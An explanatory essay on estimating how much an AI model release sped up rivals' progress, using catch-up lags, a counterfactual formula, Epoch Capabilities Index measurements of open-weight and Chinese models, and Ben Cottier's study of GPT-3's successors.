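# What competitors' catch-up times reveal about whether an AI release sped up progress

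## From a catch-up lag to a claim about acceleration

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and training each model takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Developers measure that effort as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. When one company, the leader, reaches a new level of capability, rivals usually reach it soon after, and these are called followers. The catch-up lag is the time between the leader reaching that level and the first follower reaching it, which people usually measure from one public release to the other.

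How long a model stays in first place gives a rough idea of how long competitors take to catch up. The research organisation Epoch AI ranks models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped that index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that even open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026.

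Suppose a follower matches a leader after three months. The same lag could reflect very different amounts of acceleration. If the follower was nearly there already and would have finished on the same day whatever the leader did, the leader brought the capability forward by three months. But the leader may have brought it forward by years if the follower was nowhere near until it saw the release and then took three months to copy it.

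Ben Cottier studied how other laboratories came to build models like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. One reader commented that they cared less about how much longer the other laboratories had taken than about "by how much did the release of GPT3 move these projects forward". Cottier replied that this was much harder to estimate because it depends on what would have happened without the release. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), he guessed that the release sped up Google and its sister laboratory DeepMind by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months.

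In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats a discovery as making information arrive sooner. Its value is therefore "the value of having the information available earlier than it otherwise would have been" (quoted in full in Haggstrom 2014, *Superintelligence odds and ends V*). A mathematician who solves a famous problem shows great skill, but the world gains little if somebody else would soon have solved it. Bostrom adds that a slightly earlier solution can still matter a great deal if people use it at once or if urgent further work depends on it. How much an AI release sped up progress, how much that mattered, and whether it affected later models are therefore separate questions.

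### The formula

Let T_A be the date on which the leader reaches some level of capability, and T_B the date on which the follower reaches it. The catch-up lag is

L = T_B − T_A.

Anyone with a calendar and an agreed test of capability can work that out. Now let T_B0 be the date on which the follower would have arrived without the leader. If no one else would have got there sooner, the leader's counterfactual acceleration, meaning how much earlier the capability arrived because of what the leader did, is T_B0 − T_A. The follower's actual date splits that interval in two:

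T_B0 − T_A = (T_B − T_A) + (T_B0 − T_B) = L + s.

The new term, s = T_B0 − T_B, is the follower speed-up, which is how much earlier the follower arrived because of the leader. It can be negative, since a leader can also slow a follower down.

An invented example shows how much hangs on it. The leader arrives in month 0 and the follower in month 12.

| Follower speed-up (s) | Follower's date without the leader | Acceleration (L + s) | The 12-month lag as an estimate |
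|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | month 12 | 12 months | exact |
| 6 months | month 18 | 18 months | too low |
| −3 months | month 9 | 9 months | too high |

The lag equals the acceleration only when s is zero. If the leader helped the follower, the lag is a lower bound on the acceleration, and if the leader held the follower back, it is an upper bound. If the leader held the follower back by more than the lag, the acceleration is negative. For example, suppose the lag is three months and the leader set its rival back five months by hiring away the people running the project. Then L + s is −2, and the capability would have arrived two months sooner without the leader.

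The equation also shows why a short lag is poor evidence of a small acceleration. Suppose the follower would have arrived in month 18 on its own. The lag is 18 months if it learns nothing from the leader and three months if it learns enough to save 15 months of work, but the acceleration is 18 months in both cases. Each month of help shortens the lag by a month, so the lag understates the acceleration by the largest amount where rivals copied the most.

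### Three explanations of catching up

A follower can advance through independent progress, imitation, or investment that the leader's release prompted. Most real cases probably mix these, and the formula depends on how much each adds to s.

Independent progress is the progress that would have happened without the leader, and it adds nothing to s. History gives good reason to take it seriously, because inventors often converge on the same idea. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011), a critique of how patent law pictures invention, collects the evidence. Alexander Graham Bell filed for his telephone patent on the same day as Elisha Gray, who had worked independently. A 1922 survey listed 148 cases of simultaneous invention, and surveys of hundreds of important technologies show that two or more teams, working separately, reached almost all of them at nearly the same time. Lemley attributes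 this to shared knowledge, shared demand and the way most inventions add one step to a long series, all of which describe frontier AI fairly well.

"Nearly the same time" can still mean years apart. Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772, and Joseph Priestley found it independently in 1774. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* uses this example to separate how influential a discovery was from how much the world owed to the person who made it. With s at zero, Scheele's acceleration was the whole two-year lag, which is a near tie to a historian of chemistry but a long time for an AI laboratory. The record of multiple invention therefore supports the view that somebody else would have built a given model, but it gives little help in estimating whether they would have done so in three months or thirty.

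Vermont (2006) proposed a stricter test of independence for patent law in *Independent Invention as a Defense to Patent Infringement*. American law generally gave a second inventor no rights, even one who had never heard of the first. Vermont argued that such inventors should have a defence if they had created the invention before receiving notice that someone else already had. Under the same test, an AI follower's model counts as independent if the follower finished it before learning of the leader's, because the leader's announcement cannot then have sped it up. The test cannot settle whether the announcement affected a laboratory that started before it and finished after it. That laboratory may have changed nothing, or it may have dropped a failing plan and adopted the leader's.

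Vermont also argues from Bayes' theorem, which says that an observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. He reasons that when two inventors independently produce the same thing at about the same time, this is evidence that a smaller reward would still have brought the invention about without undue delay. But his argument starts from inventors who are known to have worked independently. With AI laboratories, independence is in doubt, and closeness in time is weaker evidence for it. Suppose an observer gives even odds to "the follower was nearly there" and "the follower copied", and a lag of three months or less would occur in 60% of cases where the follower was nearly there and 20% of cases where it copied. Seeing such a lag moves the odds to three to one in favour of independence. If copying is so easy that it also takes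 three months or less in 60% of cases, the odds stay even.

Imitation, the second source of catching up, is a follower's use of what the leader revealed. The follower may copy the method, train on the model's outputs, or simply learn that the approach works. This last lesson is easy to underrate because it leaves no trace in the follower's code. Yet *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Rethink Priorities' summary of Cottier's project, identifies it as the apparent bottleneck for DeepMind and Google. They seem to have lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 were so useful and that making them larger would improve them so predictably. Across all the developers in the study, however, the main obstacle was access to enough computing power.

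The value of s depends on both the leader and the follower, so no single value of s describes a release. A rich laboratory that lacks only the idea can save a great deal of time once it sees the idea work, while a poor one may learn just as much from the same release and still be unable to act on it.

Imitation can make s very large. The essay on impact and value contrasts the discovery of oxygen with the work of Richard Montague, who transformed formal semantics by using tools from logic to study meaning in language. The essay considers it unlikely that anyone else would have applied those tools for a long time. Once Montague had done so, other scholars could learn the method by reading him, so the gap between his work and the first imitation would be a very poor estimate of how long the method would have taken to appear without him.

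Prompted investment is the money, staff and computing power that a follower commits because of the leader's release. It also makes s positive, but usually with a delay, because a company that doubles its budget must still find chips, house them and hire people to use them. A lag of a few months leaves little time for that, so new spending will tend to affect later models more than the first one that matches the leader's. If the follower's board would have approved the same budget half a year later, after some other company's release, the leader should get credit only for bringing the spending forward by half a year.

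In practice, these effects are hard to separate. Cottier could not tell whether the speed-up he guessed at came from insider knowledge of GPT-3, its publication or the excitement that followed. The effects also need not be additive, because a convincing demonstration often brings in funding, without which it might have changed nothing.

But a leader can also slow others down by hiring their best staff, buying chips they need or taking them to court. Lemley writes that the Wright brothers' patent lawsuits delayed better aircraft from Glenn Curtiss and others by more than a decade, which would put s far below zero. Obstruction does not always work as intended, however. James Watt's broad patent on his steam engine pushed rivals towards different designs, and in Lemley's account one of those designs finally made steam engines practical.

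### Without the leader, compared with what?

"Without the leader" is still vague, and the value of s depends on what we take it to mean. The earlier example with a lag of 12 months can illustrate this.

Suppose first that the leader trains its model but does not release it. Rivals lose the paper, the demonstrations and the chance to study the model's outputs. They may still hear about it, since staff talk and change jobs; Cottier suspects that such leaks do happen between laboratories. If rumour had already given the follower everything it was going to use, the release added nothing. Then s is 0, and the release made the capability publicly available 12 months early. (Whether a model that sits unreleased inside a company has "arrived" at all is a question of measurement.)

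Suppose instead that the leader never builds the model. Then there are no rumours and no departing engineers who know that the approach works, so the follower takes until month 18. In that case, s is 6 and the acceleration is 18 months.

Or suppose the company never existed. Some of its researchers would have worked for the follower, which might have arrived in month 9 with their help. In that case, s is −3 and the acceleration is nine months. People who write about choosing a career for its social effects call this problem replaceability. *Superintelligence 29*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes it as a complicated rearrangement of who works on what and when, in which solving a problem today frees whoever would have solved it later to do something else.

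All three figures can be correct for one history with one lag, because each compares what happened with a different alternative. A company choosing a release date needs the comparison in which it holds the model back, while someone deciding whether to found or fund a new laboratory needs the comparison in which the laboratory does not exist. The length of the delay also matters. If the real alternative to releasing now is releasing in two months, the acceleration cannot exceed two months, however slow the rivals are, because the leader itself would then supply the capability.

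Researchers can't observe any of these alternative dates, so they have to estimate T_B0 from the follower's plans, from what its staff say, or from the trend before the release. Cottier used the trend when he judged that GPT-3 had come about 11 months earlier than expected.

The first follower might not have been the first to arrive without the leader. Suppose there is a third laboratory, C. The first follower, B, arrives in month 12, but the leader saved it six months, so without the leader it would have arrived in month 18. C arrives in month 14 and was saved only one month, so it would have arrived in month 15. C would therefore have come first, and the acceleration is 15 months, not the 18 that B's figures alone would give. In general, the acceleration is the smallest value of L + s (the lag plus the time the leader saved that rival) among all the rivals. If the leader slowed none of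 them, the first follower's lag is a lower bound on the acceleration and its L + s is an upper bound, which here gives a range of 12 to 18 months. If the leader slowed the first follower, that follower's lag is an upper bound regardless of what the other rivals were doing.

Removing one laboratory at a time can also make each laboratory's contribution look like zero when their combined contribution is large. Haggstrom raises this problem against Bostrom's way of valuing discoveries, using the example of two groups of mathematicians who announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the groups worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing to the first, and that without both groups the world would have waited another ten years. If only one group is removed, the proof still arrives on the same day, so by this measure neither group's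 work was worth anything. If both are removed, the proof arrives ten years late.

If three AI laboratories work independently and release equally good models in the same week, each can truthfully claim that its own model did not bring the capability forward. Together, though, they may have brought it forward by years. L + s estimates what would have happened without one of the laboratories, but not what would have happened if all three had agreed to wait.

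## How a catch-up lag is measured

The catch-up lag, L, is the time between two dates, so it depends on which dates are chosen and what counts as a match. Those choices can change L severalfold. When the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026, the model was about two months behind the leading American models on some tests and about eight months behind on others.

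### Release dates and capability dates

Release dates are convenient because they are public. But a laboratory normally has a finished model for a while before it releases it, and spends that time on testing and preparation. Suppose the leader withholds its finished model for w_A months and the follower withholds its own for w_B months. The leader then had the capability at T_A − w_A and the follower had it at T_B − w_B, so the lag in capability is

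(T_B − w_B) − (T_A − w_A) = L + w_A − w_B.

The gap between release dates equals the actual lag if both developers wait equally long to release a finished model. But say the leader waits five months, the follower waits one, and the follower releases three months after the leader. The follower then finished its model seven months after the leader did.

Outsiders occasionally learn something about w_A. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) notes that Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April and gave access only to selected organisations. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scores nearly the same on Epoch AI's index, came out on 9 June. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027. That would be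 11 months after the announcement, more than 12 months after Anthropic's staff got the model, or about nine months after the release of Fable 5. The analyst used the April date, partly because nobody outside the laboratories knows when staff got access to the other models in the comparison.

The problem is probably getting worse. In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If followers release their models promptly, w_A is larger than w_B, and the release lag understates how far behind they are.

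Longer waits before the leader's releases can also make followers appear to catch up when they have not. Suppose a follower is always seven months behind in capability and releases each model immediately. If the leader starts withholding its models for five months instead of one, the release lag falls from six months to two. scaling01 suspects that this partly explains why Kimi K3, announced by the Chinese start-up Moonshot in July 2026, looked so close to the American frontier. If the leader never releases its model, the public record has no T_A, and the follower will look like the leader.

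Capability dates are better for measuring how far ahead a laboratory is, while release dates are better for finding when the public got a capability, or how long rivals had to study a model before they matched it. Using both can also help show whether a follower worked independently. If L is smaller than w_B, the follower finished its model before the leader released anything, so it passes Vermont's test of independence unless it had heard about the leader's model some other way.

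### How Epoch AI's index works

The simplest definition of a match is that the follower reaches the leader's score on one benchmark. But one benchmark covers only a few skills, and within a year or two the best models may all score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids these problems by combining dozens of benchmarks, including old, easy ones and new, hard ones.

The method comes from educational testing, where it is called item response theory. Examiners use it to estimate how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. For the ECI, the models are the students and each benchmark is a question. If model m has capability C_m, its expected score on benchmark b is

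score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b (C_m − D_b))).

D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope, a_b, is how sharply scores rise with capability. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, models with capabilities of 130, 140 and 150 would score 27%, 50% and 73%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the real models' scores.

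Models that took different tests can still be compared, as long as enough other models' results link those tests. Suppose a model from 2023 took only tests 1 and 2, and a model from 2026 took only tests 3 and 4. If enough other models took both test 2 and test 3, their results show how much harder test 3 is than test 2, which puts all four tests and both models on the same scale. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

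scaling01 gives an example of how well this can work, using Anthropic's own version of the index. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a difficulty slightly above the capability of Claude 3 Opus, so the model should score just under 50%. It actually scored 50.4%.

A single number can still hide uneven abilities, because a model can catch up at different times on different tasks. Kimi K3 was about as good as the best American models at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. But on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

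### A worked example

Moonshot released an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.6 in the table Epoch AI published the following month, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The first closed model to reach 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.1 came out five days before Gemini 3 Pro but scored only 149.7, and GPT-5 Pro, the previous leader, scored 150.2.

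Repeating the search with each end of the confidence interval gives very different lags:

| Score assumed for Kimi K2.6 | First closed model to reach it | Release date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148.4 (low end) | GPT-5 (150.0) | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| 151.6 (best estimate) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| 159.3 (high end) | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | 23 April 2026 | none; Kimi K2.6 was three days earlier |

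So Kimi K2.6 could have been more than eight months behind, or it could briefly have been the best model released. The eight-month figure also depends on a narrow margin. OpenAI's o3-pro, from June 2025, scored 148.1, and if the low end of Kimi's interval had been a third of a point lower, that lag would have been more than ten months.

This range exaggerates the uncertainty, however, because it varies Kimi's score while holding every other score fixed. For most of the recent leading models in the table, the interval extends seven or eight points above the best estimate but only about three below, which suggests that the models share much of the error. If Epoch AI has misjudged the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, all the strongest models' scores will be wrong in the same direction, and the order in which they reached a given level will change less than the separate intervals imply.

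Models also improve in jumps, so a follower rarely matches a leader's score exactly. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost two points above Kimi K2.6, while GPT-5 Pro, released on 7 October 2025, scored more than one point below it. Counting from GPT-5 Pro makes the lag 6.4 months instead of five. In such cases, scaling01 reports both lags and an estimate between them based on how close the follower's score is to each model's. For Kimi K2.6, that estimate is about 5.8 months.

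A measured lag can change after the fact, because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as it adds results and revises its method. In the table accompanying Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 134.8. The first closed model at that level was o1-mini, released exactly ten months earlier. By May 2026, Kimi K2's score had risen to 140.6, although neither the model nor any of the release dates had changed. The first closed model at the new level was o1, which reduced the lag to about seven months.

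OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached this level before Kimi K2.6 did. It scored 153.7 and came out on 11 December 2025, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. An estimate of how much earlier the capability arrived because of Google should start with those 23 days. Kimi's five months measure how long people had to wait for a version they could download. The other lags for open-weight models are likewise not lower bounds on how much the leader accelerated the capability itself, since a closed rival might have supplied it much sooner.

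### Why eight points became four months

Epoch AI's four-month lag for 2026 seems to disagree with another of its numbers. Over the same period, the best open-weight model was on average eight ECI points below the best closed model. The frontier has been rising by about 15 points a year, and at that speed eight points take

8 ÷ 15 × 12 = 6.4 months.

Most of the difference comes from what Epoch AI counts as a match. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available. They found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that open-weight model, and counted the days since. To judge significance, they rebuilt the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. They treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these versions, so a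 closed model could be ahead in 94% of them and still count as matched.

The eight-point gap is the difference between the two best estimates, with no such allowance. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six, close to the 6.4 months that the trend implies. At 15 points a year, progress over four months is five points, so the looser rule in effect ignores about three of the eight.

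Under the looser rule, noisier scores shorten the measured lag, because they make it harder to show that a closed model is significantly better. If two laboratories were equally far behind, the one with fewer benchmark results would seem closer. Six months is therefore the better estimate of how far behind open-weight models were on this index, and four months is closer to a lower limit.

Dividing by the trend is also approximate. Epoch AI compares the eight-point gap to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The frontier moved more slowly than average during that period, so the same number of points took longer.

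All of these lags measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, so they leave out whatever the follower has not matched yet. Kimi K3 fell between two OpenAI models from February and March 2026 on scaling01's preliminary ECI estimate, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Yet scaling01 expected Chinese laboratories to need 11 months to match Mythos Preview, or a little under nine if the fastest of them kept up their pace. An average of only completed catch-ups will miss the longest leads until somebody closes them.

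### One model, five lags

Several groups have measured DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it shows how much the choice of test matters. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI used a task-level version of item response theory, weighted the five subjects equally, and fitted trend lines to the best American and Chinese models. It concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind and performed similarly to GPT-5.

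On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, by contrast, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The result is similar on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular index whose makers choose each benchmark's weight by hand. Using that index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that DeepSeek V4 was 2.2 months behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first closed model to score as highly.

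The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), and found that the lag depends on the length of the task. On 70 short tasks, DeepSeek V4 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI also asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek V4 did worse on this attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even then.

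CAISI's detailed results help to explain the spread. DeepSeek V4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and one of the two science benchmarks, and came within a point of it on the other. But it did much worse on three tests:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2: abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
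| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

An index of mostly math and science questions would have put DeepSeek V4 level with a model from February 2026. But CAISI's combined scores imply that Claude Opus 4.6 had about three times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task.

### Public and private tests

Instead of combining benchmarks, analysts can measure the time between a closed model first passing a certain score on one benchmark, say 45%, and an open-weight model passing the same score. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, this method gave lags of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Similarly, two of the three tests on which DeepSeek V4 struggled most, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, are not public.

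The most likely reason is that developers tune their models to tests they can see. They may do this deliberately, by trying out changes and keeping those that raise the score, or accidentally, by letting test questions into the training data. Every developer has some incentive to do it, but Epoch AI thinks makers of open-weight models probably do it more aggressively, so it warns that its four-month estimate may be too low. A developer's choice of which results to publish has a similar effect. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of them. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 tested vision or the use of software tools, and none tested hacking, biology or the handling of very long documents.

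Private tests can err in the other direction, making the lag look longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run open-weight models through other companies instead of the developer's own servers, and those companies' setups sometimes make the models slightly worse. A leading developer may also have access to the questions, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. If that access raised OpenAI's scores, its models would seem to have reached each level earlier than they did. Evaluators also usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a level early through a lucky result.

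These problems probably don't explain the eight-month lag CAISI measured. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 itself, using the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond to check for errors. It had also committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which the model did badly.

It is harder to tell whether a test's secrecy matters more than the skill it measures. Private benchmarks tend to involve unfamiliar puzzles and long practical tasks, and followers may be weaker at those. The hacking benchmark on which DeepSeek V4 scored 32% draws on challenges from an existing training platform, so secret questions cannot be the whole explanation. Either way, a lag measured only on public tests probably understates the lag in general ability. If a follower has matched the leader only on the tests it practised for, the date used for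 T_B is too early.

### Estimates for open-weight and Chinese models

Epoch AI also later found longer lags on particular skills than on its general index. Its *Open-weight models*, a page listing its findings, includes an October 2026 estimate for hacking skills, based on a version of the ECI limited to that subject. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

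CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while most of the other estimates in the table compare open-weight models with closed ones. This difference matters little in 2026 because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

| Source and date | Follower | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | best open-weight models, 2023 to 2025 | ECI | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4, or 6 with a strict match |
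| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | nine benchmarks, some private | 8 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | hacking | 4 on short tasks, almost 7 on long ones |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6 to 7 |

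The two rows for Kimi K3 differ only in the index used, yet one lag is more than three times the other. scaling01 calculates that short coding problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Those skills are commercially valuable and highly visible, so followers have good reason to work on them first.

Some estimates that sound different are compatible. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in hacking, while CAISI judged it "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". At the pace of progress in 2026, a model that far behind could also be significantly less capable. AISI treats its result on long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly.

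It is also unclear whether followers are getting closer. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models were six to ten months behind in hacking through most of 2025, so its newer figure is an improvement for them. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag fell from almost ten months for DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, to between two and three and a half months in 2026. But Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months to four, and on the 17 separate benchmarks the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. The increase in Epoch AI's estimate may mean little, because the first figure is an average over nearly three years and the second over five months. The narrowing on the Artificial Analysis index may also mean little if followers have only become better at the kinds of test it contains.

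## GPT-3 and the models that followed it, 2020 to 2022

In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. That was ten times as many as any earlier dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples typed in by the user. Given several English sentences with French translations and then one without, it would supply the missing translation. Earlier models had usually needed thousands of examples and extra training for each new task.

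OpenAI got this result mainly by making the model bigger. GPT-3's design was almost the same as that of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers had reported that a language model's prediction errors shrink along a smooth curve as training compute grows. Brown and colleagues found that this trend continued almost unchanged through a further hundredfold increase in compute.

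Experts had not agreed beforehand that making models much larger would work. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, doubling the size of the largest models had recently raised the best score by only 1.5%, and some researchers had concluded that much larger models and datasets were "not the path forward". GPT-3 scored 76%, or 86% when shown examples, against a previous best of 68%. Participants in a later workshop still found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scale, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). So rivals could learn a great deal from GPT-3 even if they already had the chips and engineers to build it.

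### What OpenAI published and withheld

The GPT-3 paper described most of the method for building the model. It listed the number of layers, the learning rate and other settings for eight sizes of model, and how much of the training text came from each source. OpenAI did not release the training code, the dataset or the trained parameters. Outsiders could use GPT-3 only through an API, a service that ran the model on OpenAI's computers.

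OpenAI also waited before publishing. Ben Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that it finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before the paper came out, and could have published four months sooner. A senior member of OpenAI told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held the paper back partly out of concern about advanced AI. The same person described the wait as stressful because another laboratory might publish first, though Cottier could not tell whether that worry was justified.

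### Cottier's study

Cottier's project for Rethink Priorities is the most detailed attempt to estimate how GPT-3 affected the models that followed it. He spent about 500 hours on it, mostly between April and August 2022. He read papers and other public records, and interviewed or emailed about 30 experts, of whom roughly 17 had worked on large language models. He wrote nine case studies, covering GPT-3 and eight similar models.

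Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it is dense, learned to predict text, and used at least 10²³ arithmetic operations in training. GPT-3 used about three times that. He acknowledges in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* that compute is a flawed proxy for ability, because a developer can waste any amount of it. Seven of the nine case studies meet the definition. The other two, PanGu-alpha and GPT-NeoX-20B, were clearly worse than GPT-3, but he included them because their developers' difficulties were informative.

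Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models that came before Meta's OPT-175B, and none was an exact copy. DeepMind's Gopher was larger, while others used a different language or a different way of splitting up text. Cottier thinks this is because researchers get more recognition for a model that is better or at least new. That incentive also affects the lags, because a laboratory that could have copied GPT-3 quickly may appear in the record only when it finishes a more ambitious model.

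Cottier warns that many of his figures could be wrong by a large factor and that all his cases come from one narrow field. Many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

### Gopher's missing year

DeepMind trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, for 920 hours in November and December 2020. It published nothing about the model until December 2021, when *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reported that Gopher beat the best earlier language models on 100 of 124 tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60% and GPT-3 scored 44%.

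The year of silence makes a large difference to the lag:

| Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind finishes Gopher, December 2020 | 7 |
| OpenAI publishes GPT-3, May 2020 | Naver announces HyperCLOVA, May 2021 | 12 |
| OpenAI finishes GPT-3, about October 2019 | DeepMind finishes Gopher, December 2020 | 14 |
| OpenAI publishes GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind publishes Gopher, December 2021 | about 19 |

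Cottier uses the seven months DeepMind had the GPT-3 paper before it finished a better model. That figure is the most useful for judging what DeepMind could have learned from the paper, but the 14 months are a fairer measure of how far behind DeepMind was. Someone who relied on publications would have named HyperCLOVA, from the South Korean company Naver, as the first follower instead.

Forecasters also couldn't account for Gopher during the year it was unpublished. In September 2021, a group of 73 forecasters expected the best MMLU score to reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. A straight line between those predictions passes 60%, Gopher's score, around the end of 2022, about two years after Gopher was trained.

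Cottier thinks DeepMind could have published nine months sooner. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, told him that DeepMind withheld the model to limit the spread of things that could cause harm, and Cottier suspects that it delayed publication for the same reason.

### OPT-175B

Meta set out to copy GPT-3 and share the result. It released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Researchers could apply for the model's parameters, and the team also published its code and a logbook of the problems it ran into. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) described the model as comparable to GPT-3, with a seventh of the carbon footprint.

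OPT-175B only just met Cottier's standard for a model as good as GPT-3. It was about 2% less accurate on average across the 14 benchmarks used to test both models. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse overall, in which case Meta had not really caught up after 23 months.

That 23-month lag mostly reflects when Meta decided to start. Its project took 78 days from its start to a trained model, and the paper followed about four months later. Meta must therefore have started in about October 2021, some 17 months after GPT-3's publication.

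Companies that waited also paid less for training. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, chiefly because Meta could use a newer Nvidia chip that is up to six times as efficient. Nvidia would presumably have sold that chip without GPT-3, so the saving counts as independent progress, but Meta's decision to build a copy of GPT-3 depended on GPT-3.

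### Did GPT-3 come 11 months early?

Cottier also asked when people in the field would have expected a model like GPT-3, going by what they knew just before it appeared. His answer was April 2021, or 11 months after the actual date, with a 90% interval of five to 17 months. He combined three estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Months early | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | 25 | 30% | 7.5 |
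| Upper range of that trend | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Total | | | 10.9 |

For the first estimate, Cottier took five trend lines fitted to different sets of AI models and read off when each would reach GPT-3's training compute. They gave delays of 9, 17, 22, 33 and 75 months, with a weighted average of 25. This estimate accounts for more than two-thirds of the total despite its modest weight, and it is probably much too high. The trend describes a typical notable model, but GPT-3 was the largest of its kind and therefore ahead of the average, as Cottier acknowledges. The 75-month figure also comes from a short, noisy trend. Without it, the first estimate falls to about 19 months and the total to about nine.

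The second estimate deals with this problem by allowing for unusually large models. Cottier saw on a graph that models often used about ten times as much compute as the trend for language models would predict, so he asked when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, and got July 2020. This is closer to the right question, but he judged the tenfold allowance by eye, and the answer is very sensitive to it. The trend rises tenfold every 15 months. With a threefold allowance, GPT-3 would have been about ten months early by this method, and the total would be nearly 15 months.

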